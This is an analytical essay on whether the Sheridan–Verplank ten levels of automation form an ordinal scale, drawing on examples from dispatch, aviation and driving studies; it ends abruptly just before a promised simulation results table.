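# Do levels of automation form an ordinal scale?

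## The ten-level scale and what an ordinal scale requires

A level of automation is a numbered description of how a person and a computer divide the work of making a decision and carrying it out. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up the best-known set of levels at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1978. Its ten levels range from level 1, where the person does everything, to level 10, where the computer does everything and ignores the person. At the levels in between, they share the work in various ways. For example, the computer may make a suggestion and wait for approval.

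The ten-level list began as an aid to engineers designing undersea vehicles, and researchers have since applied it in other fields. *Human control of AI systems*, a 2024 paper, describes it as a widely adopted way to assess human control of artificial agents, and as a continuing influence on how organisations judge how advanced an agent is. *Human–Robot Interaction in Agriculture*, a 2023 review, uses a ten-point version to rate farm robots, with higher numbers for more autonomy. Both papers treat the number as a rank, so a robot at level 7 counts as more automated than one at level 6. That may be right, but the numbering alone does not establish it, because numbers can also serve only as labels, as they do for bus routes.

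### Where the scale came from

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviews what engineers then knew about working under water by remote control. A teleoperator is a machine with sensors and motors that a person operates from a distance, here typically a small submersible with a mechanical arm. The report covers underwater search, object recovery, programming languages for manipulator arms and models of operator performance. According to the Naval Ocean Systems Center, a US Navy laboratory that was developing its own manipulator, the Office of Naval Research sponsored Sheridan's work on such systems.

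Working an arm like this by hand from a ship is slow and leads to mistakes. A robot that could do the job alone would have solved the problem, but Sheridan and Verplank held that no such robot existed and that nobody yet understood how to build one. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011), a critical essay on the levels, identifies two proposals in their report for getting around this. The first was supervisory control, in which a person hands a task to a machine, watches it work and steps in when necessary. For example, an operator might teach the arm once how to unscrew a nut and leave the remaining nuts to the computer. The second was the levels themselves, intermediate arrangements that would bring some of the benefits of autonomy without a fully autonomous machine.

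The levels started out as a survey of design options, which a designer can use whether or not the options form a ranking. But the idea of more and less automation was there from the beginning. The abstract of the 1978 report treats operator control as a function of "degree of automation", and the two ends of the list are plainly extremes of something. Johnson and colleagues quote Sheridan's later comment that readers had taken the published descriptions "more seriously than were expected".

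### The short list and the longer table

Researchers usually quote the scale's wording from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). The levels are paraphrased below.

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person makes every decision and takes every action |
| 2 | Offers the full set of possible decisions or actions |
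| 3 | Cuts the set down to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts automatically |
| 7 | Acts automatically, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Informs the person only if the person asks |
| 9 | Informs the person only if the computer decides to |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts on its own, ignoring the person |

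The levels in this table differ in several aspects of automation. Level 2 concerns option generation, which means producing the possible actions from which someone will choose. Levels 3 and 4 concern selection, which means narrowing those options and choosing one. Levels 5 to 7 differ mainly in the execution rule, the condition under which the chosen action goes ahead. That condition may be the person's approval or the absence of a veto, or there may be no condition. Levels 7 to 9 differ in feedback, which is what the computer tells the person about what it has done or is about to do.

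Several of the lines are also incomplete on their own. The published list joins them with "or" and "and" almost into one long sentence, so level 5 refers back to the suggestion in level 4, and level 8 mentions only that the computer informs the human. A reader has to infer from level 7 that the computer at level 8 has already chosen and acted. The wording also changes between versions. In an article on the aviation-safety site SKYbrary, Sheridan has the level 3 computer prioritize the alternatives, whereas the 2000 wording has it discard most of them.

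The 1978 original was a three-page table and was more explicit than the short list. Johnson and colleagues complain that frequent use of the short list has made people forget what the table contained. One column described the interaction, a second listed the human's functions and a third listed the computer's. Arrows between the human and computer columns showed which function led to which. The table described the functions with six verbs: a party *requests* options, *gets* them, *selects* an action, *approves* it, *starts* it or *tells* the other party about it.

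At level 1 the human gets the options, selects one and starts the action, and the computer plays no part in the decision. Johnson and colleagues also redraw level 6, adding the telling functions from level 8 so that all six verbs appear together. In the redrawn version, the human requests options and the computer gets them. The human then requests a selection and the computer selects an option. Once the human approves it, the computer starts the action. The human may also ask what happened, and the computer then tells the human. Johnson and colleagues draw this last arrow dashed because the action can go ahead whether or not anybody asks for a report.

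In this scheme, only the human has the function of requesting, and only the computer has the function of telling. Johnson and colleagues infer from this an unstated assumption that a person sets the activity going and must then monitor it. They also note that stopping is not among the six functions, even though the description of level 6 says that the computer informs the human "in plenty of time to stop it".

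The original table had two qualifications that the short list omits. In a footnote, Sheridan and Verplank mentioned other possible variations, so they evidently did not think there were exactly ten ways to divide a decision. The table's title also limited the levels to "a single elemental decisive step". Level 10 therefore meant full autonomy over one step, such as closing a gripper around a nut, not over a whole dive. Johnson and colleagues object that later researchers have stretched the levels to cover all the activity of large teams of people and machines.

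### Four kinds of scale

The psychologist S. S. Stevens sorted scales of measurement into four types in 1946. One way to tell them apart is to ask which recodings of the numbers would lose no information.

On a nominal scale, the numbers are only names. A city could renumber all its bus routes, and the new numbers would identify the routes as well as the old ones did, as long as no two routes shared a number.

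An ordinal scale ranks items but doesn't measure the distance between them. The classic example is Mohs's scale of mineral hardness, which also runs from 1 (talc) to 10 (diamond). A mineral ranks above another if it can scratch the other. Any monotone recoding, which replaces the numbers with others in the same order, works equally well. Diamond could be 1,000 instead of 10, as long as every other mineral stays below it.

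On an interval scale, equal differences between numbers represent equal differences in the thing measured. The only permitted recodings have the form *y* = *ax* + *b*, with *a* positive. Temperature in Celsius is an example, and it converts to Fahrenheit by *F* = 1.8*C* + 32. The rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius equals the rise from 20 to 30, and the rises remain equal in Fahrenheit, where the temperatures are 50, 68 and 86. But 20 degrees Celsius is not "twice as warm" as 10, since 68 is not twice 50. Statements that one quantity is twice another require a ratio scale, such as length, which has a true zero and permits only recodings of the form *y* = *ax*, such as converting metres to feet.

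The distinction matters when we average the ten levels. Suppose one hospital has three automated systems, at levels 3, 4 and 10, and another has three systems at level 5. The averages are 5.7 and 5, so the first hospital looks more automated. Suppose we then add 10 to every level from 5 upward, on the grounds that a computer that carries out actions is very different from one that only gives advice. The levels are still in the same order, but the first hospital now has 3, 4 and 20, with an average of 9, while the second has an average of 15 and looks more automated.

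If the levels form only an ordinal scale, the two codings are equally good, and the question of which hospital has the higher average level has no answer. The medians, however, stay in the same order. They are 4 in the first hospital and 5 in the second, and after the recoding they are 4 and 15. On an interval scale the averages would also have stayed in the same order, because *y* = *ax* + *b* transforms both in the same way. Some statistical tests depend on the coding as the averages do, which matters in practice once experimenters use level as a variable.

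### What a ranking needs

An ordinal scale is the weaker claim, but it is still a claim. Write *a* ≻ *b* for "*a* is more automated than *b*". For the ten levels to form a ranking, the following have to hold:

- If *a* ≻ *b*, then it is not also the case that *b* ≻ *a*.
- If *a* ≻ *b* and *b* ≻ *c*, then *a* ≻ *c*. This is transitivity.
- For any two different levels, either *a* ≻ *b* or *b* ≻ *a*. Every pair is comparable.

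A relation can lack any of these properties. In rock, paper, scissors, "beats" holds in exactly one direction between any two different moves, but it goes in a circle, so it is not transitive and the three moves cannot be ranked. The order of ordinary numbers has all of these properties. Anyone who gives ten levels ten different numbers and reads the numbers as ranks is therefore asserting that the properties hold across all 45 pairs of levels.

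One can rank the hardness of minerals by checking which scratches which, but automation has no equivalent test. One system may be more automated than another in some respects and less automated in others, which makes the two hard to rank.

Choosing a flat involves the same difficulty. Suppose that all anyone cares about is floor area and rent, and that three flats are on offer:

| Flat | Floor area | Monthly rent |
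|---|---|---|
| A | 80 m² | €900 |
| B | 70 m² | €1,000 |
| C | 100 m² | €1,200 |

Flat A is larger and cheaper than flat B, so A dominates B. In general, one thing dominates another if it is at least as good on every dimension and better on at least one. For automation, "at least as good" means "at least as automated" and "better" means "more automated". Flat C is larger than both A and B but costs more than either. C is therefore incomparable with each of them, meaning that neither flat in the pair dominates the other. An ordering that leaves some pairs incomparable is called a partial order.

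We can't treat an incomparable pair as a tie and give both members the same rank. If A tied with C, and C tied with B, then A would have to tie with B, but A is better than B.

One can still rank the flats by putting a price on space. Flat C has 20 square metres more than A and costs €300 more, so C ranks above A if a square metre is worth more than €15 a month. C ranks above B if a square metre is worth more than about €6.70. At €20 the order is C, A, B; at €10 it is A, C, B; at €5 it is A, B, C. A ranks above B in all three because A dominates B. The orders differ only because of the price put on a square metre, which is not in the list of flats.

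Some pairs of automated devices have no clear order. A person sets the temperature on a thermostat, which then runs the boiler without needing anyone's approval. A satellite navigator finds possible routes and picks one, but the driver does the driving. The navigator is more automated in generating and selecting options, while the thermostat is more automated in execution. Ranking them by overall automation would require a rule for weighing these functions against each other.

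In a proposal for rethinking human control of AI, the computer scientist Shneiderman (2020) raises a related objection to a single list that runs from human control to computer autonomy. On such a list, more of one means less of the other, so a designer cannot aim for a high level of both. To make that possible, Shneiderman treats the level of automation and the level of human control as two separate dimensions.

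The ten levels may still be in order. Dominance is transitive, so if each level dominates the one just below it, all 45 comparisons follow from the nine steps. One step can concern execution and another feedback, as long as no step hands back to the person something that a lower level had automated. If a step did that while also automating something else, the two levels would be incomparable, and ranking one above the other would require a judgement about which change counts for more.

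### Three separate questions

The list alone is enough to check whether the ten descriptions are in order, by comparing the levels on each dimension at each of the nine steps. Parasuraman and colleagues assume the levels are ordered when they write of a continuum "from low to high". Johnson and colleagues flatly deny it. They argue in part that the functions have no common measure, because whether starting an action counts for more than telling someone about it depends on the action and on how badly the person needs to know. They are right that the functions have no fixed order of importance, but a list could still be in order of automation if each level included everything automated at the previous level and added to it.

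Their better point is that people mean different things by autonomy. One sense is self-sufficiency, the ability to do a task without help, and another is self-directedness, freedom from outside control. The composite level 6 machine described above is somewhere in the middle of the scale, yet it is fully autonomous in the first sense, since it can do every part of the task, and not autonomous at all in the second, since it acts only at the human's initiative and direction. So one has to say which property the levels are supposed to rank before asking whether they are in order.

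The ten descriptions could be perfectly ordered and still fit few of the systems that engineers build. A thermostat, for example, has no obvious level in the 2000 wording. It gives help, which rules out level 1, but it offers no options, which rules out levels 2 to 4. From level 5 upward the computer carries out its own choice, whereas a thermostat carries out its owner's. Other systems are also hard to place. Even among systems in which the computer both produces the options and chooses among them, three execution rules (on approval, unless vetoed, automatically) and four feedback rules (always, on request, when the computer sees fit, never) make twelve combinations, which is more than the ten levels the scale has for all systems.

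A system that does many things raises a further difficulty, because its level depends on which of those things one looks at. Johnson and colleagues give the example of the DARPA Urban Challenge, a competition for driverless cars run by the US military's research agency. Some of the cars that failed could follow a road but could not deal with traffic. They were semi-autonomous at the task the organisers had set, but would have counted as fully autonomous if the task had been to follow an empty road. Parasuraman and colleagues partly address this by giving a system separate levels for acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting. But two systems with four levels each can be incomparable in the same way as the flats.

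Finally, levels can be in order without being equally spaced. Equal spacing is a stronger requirement, under which going from level 4 to 5 would add as much automation as going from 8 to 9. Mohs's scale orders minerals by hardness, and a mineralogist can place a new stone on it by scratching, but the gap in hardness between diamond, at 10, and corundum, at 9, is much larger than the gap between corundum and topaz, at 8.

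## Levels 1 to 4: who produces and narrows the options

At levels 1 to 4 the person always makes the final decision, and in the 2000 wording the computer never carries anything out. The levels differ only in where the options come from and how many of them reach the person, so this is the part of the scale most likely to be in order.

Suppose an ambulance dispatcher has twenty crews and takes an emergency call. At level 1 the dispatcher finds out by radio which crews could go, and picks one. At level 2 a screen lists all twenty crews and the dispatcher picks one. At level 3 the screen shows only three crews, and at level 4 it shows one, which the dispatcher can send or not.

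The step from level 1 to level 2 automates option generation, and the next two steps automate selection. At levels 3 and 4 the computer discards options, and the two levels differ only in how many it keeps.

The line between levels 2 and 3 can be unclear because it depends on what counts as a "complete" set. In chess, White has exactly twenty legal opening moves, so a program can list them all. Nobody has a list of everything a doctor could do for a patient with a fever. A program can offer only the treatments its designers thought to include, so some narrowing takes place before the program runs. One program might have five treatments stored and list them all, while another might have twenty stored and cut them to five. The doctor would see five treatments either way, but the first program would be at level 2 and the second at level 3.

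### Generating and selecting are separate activities

At level 2 the computer generates options without choosing among them. A computer could instead choose among options that a person generated. For example, the dispatcher could type in three crews who know the neighbourhood and let the computer pick the one that would arrive first.

This arrangement has no obvious place on the scale. The computer gives some help, which rules out level 1, but it doesn't offer a set of alternatives, which rules out levels 2 and 3. It suggests one crew, so one could perhaps squeeze it into level 4. But then going from level 2 to level 4 could mean that the dispatcher goes back to generating the options, and level 4 would no longer be more automated than level 2 in every respect.

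A computer can also point out problems with a plan that a person has made. For example, after the dispatcher picks a crew, the computer may warn that the crew's shift ends in ten minutes. The warning may change the decision, even though the computer has neither produced an option nor chosen one. None of levels 2 to 4 describes this kind of help.

Engineers have treated these abilities as separate when planning real systems. Mississippi State University's *Situation Awareness & Levels of Automation*, a report to NASA on a 1999 project, examines the automatic flight systems of the MD-11 airliner. To study higher levels of automation, the researchers imagined adding an expert system, a program that applies specialist knowledge, to plan flight paths. It would generate flight plans, evaluate the safety and efficiency of plans (including the pilots' own) and decide which plan was best. A system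 that only evaluated plans might be useful to pilots, but it would not fit any level on the scale.

Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, present their own ten-level list, with separate columns for generating options and selecting one. Each task can go to the human, the computer or both. At the level they call "rigid system", the computer generates the options and the human selects one. At the next level up, "automated decision making", both generate options and the computer selects one. The rigid system is therefore more automated than the level above it in generating options, but less automated in selecting one.

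Separate columns can also record people and computers generating options together, a case the Sheridan–Verplank scale omits. This omission matters because Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, found that performance was worse when people and computers generated options together than when either did so alone.

Kaber and Endsley's ten levels separate writing the options from choosing among them, but they still leave out the dispatcher's arrangement above, in which the person alone writes the options and the computer alone chooses. Each job can go to the person, the computer, or both, which makes nine combinations, and the ten levels cover six of them.

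Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 table also used different verbs for generating options and selecting among them. The short list puts both activities in a single sequence, so a reader can easily mistake them for smaller and larger amounts of the same thing.

### Five versions of levels 2 to 4

The wording of these levels has changed several times, and the changes affect what the numbers mean. The table below paraphrases five versions.

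The 1978 row follows The Aerospace Corporation's *Key Issues in Human Systems Integration* (2020), slides for engineers who design satellite ground systems. The 1980 row, a later list by Sheridan, comes from *Levels of Automation in Testing*, a blog post by the software company Functionize. The 1992 row is Sheridan's simplified list as it appears in Inagaki's *Adaptive Automation* (2003), a handbook chapter on systems that shift control between people and machines. The last row comes from PetroWiki's *Levels of automation*, an oil and gas encyclopedia article that presents its eight levels as a revision of the Sheridan–Verplank scale.

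| Version | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | Computer helps with options | Computer helps with options and suggests one | Computer selects an action; person decides whether to do it |
| 1980 | Computer offers a set of options, which the person may ignore | Computer offers a restricted set | Computer offers a restricted set and suggests one |
| 1992 | Computer offers a complete set | Computer narrows it to a few | Computer suggests one |
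| 2000 | Computer offers a complete set | Computer narrows it to a few | Computer suggests one |
| Eight-level revision | Person asks the computer for options and selects one | Computer suggests options | Computer suggests options and proposes one |

Level 3 is a shortlist in the 1980, 1992 and 2000 versions, and a list of options with a recommendation in the 1978 version. In PetroWiki's version it appears to be a list that the person didn't ask for, since asking distinguishes level 2. SKYbrary's version prioritizes the alternatives but need not shorten the list. None of these versions uses level 3 for a single suggestion with no alternatives, which is level 4 in the 1992 and 2000 versions.

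If the dispatcher's screen lists all twenty crews and highlights one, it is at level 3 in the 1978 version and level 4 in PetroWiki's. Under the 2000 wording, it could be at level 2, because it shows every option, or level 4, because the computer suggests one.

PetroWiki's version also adds the question of who starts the exchange. If a computer lists twenty crews whenever a call comes in, the operator no longer has to ask for the list. But the computer generates and selects no more than a computer that lists the same crews when the operator presses a button.

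The versions also differ at level 1. Designing Buildings, an online encyclopedia for the construction industry, describes the lowest level of the 1978 scale as the operator doing the task and then turning it over to the computer to implement. In PetroWiki's version, a machine also carries out the "actual operation" at level 1. In the 2000 wording, however, the computer gives no assistance.

The older wording makes some common devices easier to place. The thermostat, which was hard to place in the 2000 version, fits the older level 1 because it carries out its owner's decision. Many of the MD-11's automatic modes would fit there too, since the Mississippi State researchers found that they often only helped pilots implement flight control actions.

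For anyone reading experiments, the versions of the scale differ most seriously on the step from level 3 to level 4. In the 1978 version, the person has a list and a suggestion at level 3, but only the computer's choice to accept or decline at level 4. In the 1980 version, level 3 provides a shortlist and level 4 adds a suggestion. In the 1992 and 2000 versions, level 3 provides only a shortlist, and level 4 replaces it with a suggestion.

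If people in an experiment made more mistakes at level 4 than at level 3, a reader who knew only the level numbers could not tell which design change to make. Under the 1978 wording, the result would suggest that taking the alternatives away does harm, so a designer should put them back. Under the 1980 wording, the alternatives are present at both levels and the harm came from adding a recommendation, so a designer should remove the recommendation.

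A citation may not show which wording a study used either. The Aerospace Corporation and PetroWiki both cite the 1978 report, but their third levels differ. The Aerospace Corporation's slides also follow the ten levels with a simplified list, which goes from suggesting alternatives to suggesting one, with no shortlist in between. As well as the level number, studies therefore need to quote the wording they used or, better still, describe what people saw on the screen.

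### What "and" and "or" imply

A scale is cumulative if each level contains everything in the levels below it. This property would be enough to put the ten levels in order.

The conjunctions in the 1992 version give some support to this reading. In Inagaki's table, the computer offers a complete set of alternatives *and* narrows it to a few, *or* suggests one, *and* executes that suggestion if the human approves. "Or" then joins each level to the next up to level 9.

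The "or" between levels 3 and 4 means that level 4 does not include level 3. At level 4, the computer suggests one option instead of giving a shortlist. So the scale is not fully cumulative, even in the version that seems most cumulative.

Level 4 might still contain level 2. That depends on how one groups the words, much as the value of 2 × 3 + 4 would depend on where one put the brackets if there were no rule about it:

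- 2 and (3 or 4): the complete set comes with either a shortlist or a single suggestion.
- (2 and 3) or 4: the complete set comes with the shortlist, but not with the single suggestion.

The table's layout supports the former. Levels 3 to 9 are indented beneath level 2, as if they all continued the line about offering a complete set. But where the 1992 wording has "and" after level 2, the 2000 wording has "or", which makes the complete set one alternative among others.

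Even with the favourable grouping, the wording leaves it unclear what the person sees. The computer could show all twenty crews and highlight one, in which case level 4 adds a suggestion to level 2 and the dispatcher loses nothing. Or it could produce the full list internally and show only its choice, so that at level 4 the dispatcher no longer sees nineteen of the crews shown at level 2.

The scale isn't always cumulative, even if we count work the computer does but doesn't show. A program can suggest one crew, which puts it at level 4, without first finding the others. For example, it could follow a fixed rule and suggest whichever crew is based in the caller's district. A level 2 program that finds all twenty crews does more to generate options.

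The cumulative reading therefore holds for some level 4 designs but not others. It works best where the definition explicitly keeps a list on display, as in PetroWiki's level 4. The 1980 level 4 also keeps a list, but only the restricted one from level 3, so the person may still have fewer options than at level 2.

### Does each step leave the person less to decide?

A better defence of the order is that the levels rank how much the person still has to decide, which doesn't require them to be cumulative. At level 1 the dispatcher has to find the crews and choose one. At level 2 the twenty crews have already been found, and the dispatcher has twenty-one choices, including sending none. At level 3 there are four choices, and at level 4 there are two, to send the crew or not.

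This defence also answers the objection about the missing options. If automation means leaving less to the person, then level 4 belongs above level 2 because it hides nineteen crews.

Level 4 leaves the person less to decide than level 2 when the suggestion is acceptable, but it can leave more when it isn't. A dispatcher at level 2 who dislikes one crew can pick another from the list. A dispatcher at level 4 who rejects the suggested crew may have to start again by radio, as at level 1.

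Suppose reading about a crew takes five seconds and finding a suitable one by radio takes three minutes. Reading the whole list at level 2 takes 100 seconds. Level 4 takes five seconds if the dispatcher accepts the suggestion and 185 seconds if not. On average, level 4 is quicker unless the dispatcher rejects more than about 53% of the suggestions. That is a high rate, so the order will often hold for the average amount of work. But it holds only because the suggestions are good enough, and the definition of a level doesn't include their quality.

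A harder test is to compare a screen where the computer ranks all twenty crews by expected arrival time with one where it suggests a single crew and gives no reasons. In the 2000 wording, the ranked list is at level 2, because it leaves out no crews, and the single suggestion is at level 4.

Yet the computer has to assess all twenty crews to rank them, which is most of the work of selecting one. The top row of the list also serves as a single suggestion, so a dispatcher in a hurry can send that crew and ignore the rest. The computer therefore does at least as much of the work when it ranks the crews as when it suggests one, even though the ranked list leaves the dispatcher more choice.

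Levels 2 to 4 are in order by how few options the person receives, but not reliably in order by how much of the work the computer does. People who call one system "more automated" than another may mean either.

Inagaki's own examples show that the two meanings can differ. Some expert systems give a set of plausible diagnoses, each with a degree of belief. Inagaki places these at level 2 or 3, and places systems that show only the diagnosis with the highest degree of belief at level 4.

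Suppose a medical program assigns a probability of 45% to a viral infection, 40% to a bacterial infection and 15% to a drug reaction. The program is at level 2 or 3 if it displays all three diagnoses, and at level 4 if it displays only "viral infection". The calculation is the same in both cases, and a programmer could move the program to the higher level by hiding two of the diagnoses.

The hidden rows could change what the doctor does. A doctor who sees that a bacterial infection is almost as likely as the top diagnosis may order a test before sending the patient home, especially if an untreated infection would be dangerous. If the doctor sees only the top diagnosis, there is less to decide but also less reason to order the test.

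Inagaki also places the traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS) at level 4. When two aircraft are in danger of colliding, TCAS gives the pilots an instruction such as "climb". They are supposed to begin the manoeuvre within five seconds, though they may disregard the instruction if they are sure it is wrong. The doctor's system is also at level 4, but the doctor may have hours to question its single diagnosis, and so has far more freedom to decide than the pilots do.

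The lack of alternatives also matters less to the pilots than to the doctor. With five seconds to act, pilots would have little use for a ranked list of manoeuvres, whereas a doctor with time to order tests could use a list of diagnoses. Inagaki gives another reason for keeping TCAS at level 4, which is that it cannot move the aircraft's controls, so the pilots have to fly the manoeuvre themselves.

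## Levels 5 to 7: approval, veto and the timing of execution

Up to level 4 the person carries out whichever action they choose, and from level 5 the computer carries it out. Inagaki (2018), in *自動化レベル* ("Levels of Automation"), imagines a level 5 version of TCAS, the collision avoidance system for aircraft. Pilots would press a button to accept its instruction, and the system would fly the manoeuvre. They would be as free to refuse as before, so the step from level 4 to level 5 adds automation without returning any control to them.

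At levels 5, 6 and 7 the computer can make the same choice, and only the rule for carrying it out differs. Suppose the dispatcher's computer has picked the crew at the north station. At level 5 it sends the crew when the dispatcher presses "approve". At level 6 it sends the crew after ten seconds unless the dispatcher presses "cancel". At level 7 it sends the crew at once and then informs the dispatcher.

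Some real systems let their operators switch between such rules. In the 2003 handbook chapter, Inagaki describes the modes of Aegis, a naval combat system. In one mode, the system prepares a weapon automatically, but an operator has to press the fire button. In another, it defends the ship without any operator, because a person might not react in time.

Inagaki, Furukawa and Itoh (2005), in *Human Interaction with Adaptive Automation*, apply the levels to a car that can steer itself along its lane. The computer detects from the force on the steering wheel that the driver is leaving the steering to the car, and it is about to hand the job back. At level 5 it would ask, "Shall I let you drive yourself?" At level 6 it would announce that it will hand over in a few seconds, and at level 7 it would report that it had just done so. The level here describes the decision to hand over rather than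 the steering, so a higher level means a more automatic handover even though the car steers less afterwards.

### What silence means

The dispatcher can agree with the computer's choice, object to it or do nothing. The table shows whether the computer sends the crew in each case.

| Level | Dispatcher agrees | Dispatcher does nothing | Dispatcher objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | No | No | No |
| 5 | Yes | No | No |
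| 6 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 7 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If the dispatcher does not respond, the computer takes no action at level 5 but acts at level 6. At level 7, the dispatcher can no longer stop the action, because the computer has already acted by the time the dispatcher can object.

Each level keeps every "yes" from the level before and adds one. These are the only sensible rules. Three responses allow eight possible rules, but under the four that levels 4 to 7 don't use, the computer would act on one response but not on a more favourable one. For example, it might send the crew when the dispatcher objects but not when the dispatcher agrees. So if only the execution rule changes, levels 4 to 7 are in order, and there is no need to judge which change counts for more.

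The middle column, however, covers people in different situations. A silent dispatcher may agree and see no need to respond, may still be reading, or may have left the room. Inagaki and colleagues describe a test on an expressway near Tokyo in which Inagaki played a tense driver in a car with the level 6 handover. He heard a voice message but missed its meaning. Because he did not object, the computer handed control to him. At the next bend he expected the car to steer, but it went straight on across the lane boundary.

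In other cases the operator's silence is the reason for the computer to act. If an Airbus A350 suddenly loses cabin pressure, the computer warns the pilots and counts down from ten. Inagaki explains that unless they cancel the warning or take manual control, the aircraft moves sideways off its course, to avoid traffic below, and begins an emergency descent. Lack of oxygen can make pilots pass out, and a level 5 system would then not descend because it needs their approval.

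Inagaki draws the main dividing line between levels 5 and 6. Up to level 5 the computer does only what a person has told it to do, and from level 6 it can act without permission. In Inagaki's view, level 6 therefore breaks the principle of human-centred automation that a person must always have final authority. But a person who is paying attention at level 6 can still veto the action, so one could also draw the line between levels 6 and 7, where the veto disappears. People who disagree about where to draw the line can still agree on the order of the three levels. They disagree about which step is bigger, and an ordinal scale does not specify the size of its steps.

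It can also be unclear whether a person has given approval. In the keynote lecture *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines*, Inagaki (2005) discusses a Boeing 757 that hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. When the ground-proximity warning sounded, the pilot pulled up and applied maximum thrust, but the speed brakes were still out from the descent. Inagaki thinks an automatic mechanism for retracting them could have prevented the crash, and argues that computers may take such life-saving actions without being told to if the operator approved them beforehand.

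Suppose a pilot gives that approval before take-off and the computer retracts the brakes three hours later. If the decision is whether to switch the mechanism on, the pilot made it. If the decision is whether to retract the brakes at that moment, nobody was asked, and the system is above level 5. The 1978 table supports the second reading because it applied to a single step.

### How long the veto lasts

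At level 6 the person has "a restricted time to veto", but the scale doesn't define how long that is. Level 6 therefore covers a range of systems, ordered by the length of the veto window.

Suppose a dispatcher wants to stop an action, and the time it takes to notice the message, read it and press "cancel" follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 10 seconds, so short times are the most common but a few are very long. The chance of stopping the action within a window of *w* seconds is 1 − e^(−*w*/10).

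| Veto window | Chance of stopping the action |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 0% |
| 1 second | 10% |
| 5 seconds | 39% |
| 10 seconds | 63% |
| 30 seconds | 95% |
| 60 seconds | 99.8% |

With a window of zero, the dispatcher has no more power to stop the action than at level 7. With a very long window, silence hardly ever leads to action, and if the dispatcher can also tell the computer to go ahead early, the system works almost like level 5.

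Two level 6 systems can therefore differ more than a level 6 system differs from a level 7 one. In the example, lengthening the veto window from 5 to 30 seconds raises the dispatcher's chance of stopping the action by 56 percentage points, while going from no veto to a 5-second window raises it by 39.

The exponential distribution favors short windows because it allows some people to react almost instantly. If reading the message always took two seconds before the rest of the process could begin, the chance of reacting within the 5-second window would be 26% instead of 39%, and nobody could react within a window shorter than two seconds.

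The person's state of mind also matters. In a computer model by Inagaki and colleagues, drivers of the same car hear an emergency alert and have two seconds to brake before the car brakes for them. Vigilant drivers take between 1.35 and 1.65 seconds, so they always brake before the car. Relaxed drivers with moderate trust in the automation take between 1.8 and 2.2 seconds, and brake before it half of the time. Drivers with complete faith in the automation take at least 2.7 seconds, so the car always brakes first.

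These drivers can act before the system does, but they can't refuse its action. The same is true of pilots using a combat aircraft system that Inagaki describes. It warns the pilot to pull up when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, and if the pilot doesn't, the computer takes control and pulls up itself. It does this even when the pilot ignores the warning because they think it is false. On the A350, by contrast, the pilots can cancel the system's action. Inagaki puts all of these systems at level 6, so a reader can't tell from the level whether the person can refuse.

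Inagaki places the combat system at level 6 in the handbook chapter, but in the keynote it stays at level 4 if the pilot responds to the warning and rises to level 6 if the pilot doesn't. Both accounts describe the same system behavior. But a level 6 rule already covers both outcomes, so assigning a different level to each one confuses the rule with what happened under it.

### Careless approval and careful watching

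Suppose the computer proposes 100 journeys, of which 90 are sensible and 10 are mistakes. At level 5, a careless dispatcher approves all 100 without reading them. At level 6, with a 30-second window, a careful dispatcher reads every proposal and tries to stop the mistakes. Given the figures above, the careful dispatcher stops 9.5 of the 10 mistakes on average, and the careless one stops none.

The dispatcher at level 6 has more influence on what happens, although the system at level 5 needs approval for everything. This doesn't put the levels in the wrong order, because the dispatchers differ as well as the systems. If the two swapped places, the careful dispatcher would stop all 10 mistakes at level 5, where there is no time limit, and the careless one would still stop none. Either dispatcher has at least as much power to prevent mistakes at level 5 as at level 6.

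Influence can also mean getting the results one wants, and in that sense level 6 can give the same person more influence than level 5. Suppose a dispatcher has time to deal with only 20 of 100 proposals, 18 of them sensible and 2 mistaken, and handles all 20 correctly at either level. At level 5, the other 80 crews stay where they are, which is right for the 8 mistaken proposals and wrong for the 72 sensible ones, so 28 of the 100 cases turn out as the dispatcher would have wished. At level 6, all 80 crews go, which is right for the 72 and wrong for the 8, so 92 cases turn out as wished.

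So level 5 better protects a person against actions they haven't agreed to, but level 6 can serve them better when they have no time to agree, as is common in emergencies. Inagaki quotes the engineer William Rouse, who pointed out that people are likely to have the least capacity to deal with an aid when they need it most.

Careless approval is a realistic worry, since people can come to rely on a computer even when it leaves the action entirely to them. Inagaki and colleagues put 20 students in a driving simulator with a level 4 system, which sounded an alert when the car ahead braked hard but did not do the emergency braking. The students took 1.62 seconds on average to brake before they had the alert, and 1.29 seconds after it had sounded correctly several times. When it then failed to sound, they took 2.63 seconds, about a second longer than before they had the system. By then they were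 partly relying on the alert instead of watching the road for themselves.

### The level between 6 and 7

A level 6 system allows time for a veto before it acts. Inagaki notes that this is too slow when a delay of two or three seconds would be disastrous. A level 7 system acts at once, but the person finds out only afterwards and may be confused by what the machine is doing, which engineers call an automation surprise.

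Inagaki, Itoh and Moray therefore added a level 6.5 in 1997, at which the computer "executes automatically upon telling the human what it is going to do". The sequences are:

- Level 6: announce, wait, act.
- Level 6.5: announce, act.
- Level 7: act, report.

Inagaki's example of level 6.5 is ATS-P, a Japanese system that sounds a warning and applies the emergency brake when a train is about to run past a stop signal. A car that brakes without warning and displays a message once it has stopped is at level 7.

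The two can be hard to tell apart. When an engine fails during take-off, some Boeing aircraft automatically move the rudder to keep the nose straight, and the pilots feel the rudder pedals move. Inagaki puts this at level 7, but the pilots learn of the action through the pedals as it happens, much as with the warning on the train.

To see the effect of waiting, Inagaki and colleagues simulated a car travelling at 100 km/h behind another car that suddenly brakes hard. The following car's cruise control can slow it only half as sharply with its ordinary brake. At level 4 the computer sounds an alert and leaves the emergency braking to the driver. At level 6 it sounds the alert, waits two seconds and brakes hard if the driver hasn't done so. At level 6.5 it sounds the alert and brakes hard immediately.

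They ran each combination of conditions 5,000 times. The table gives the number of collisions in one set of conditions, in which the drivers became less vigilant after ten uneventful slowdowns in a row and about one slowdown in ten alarmed them.

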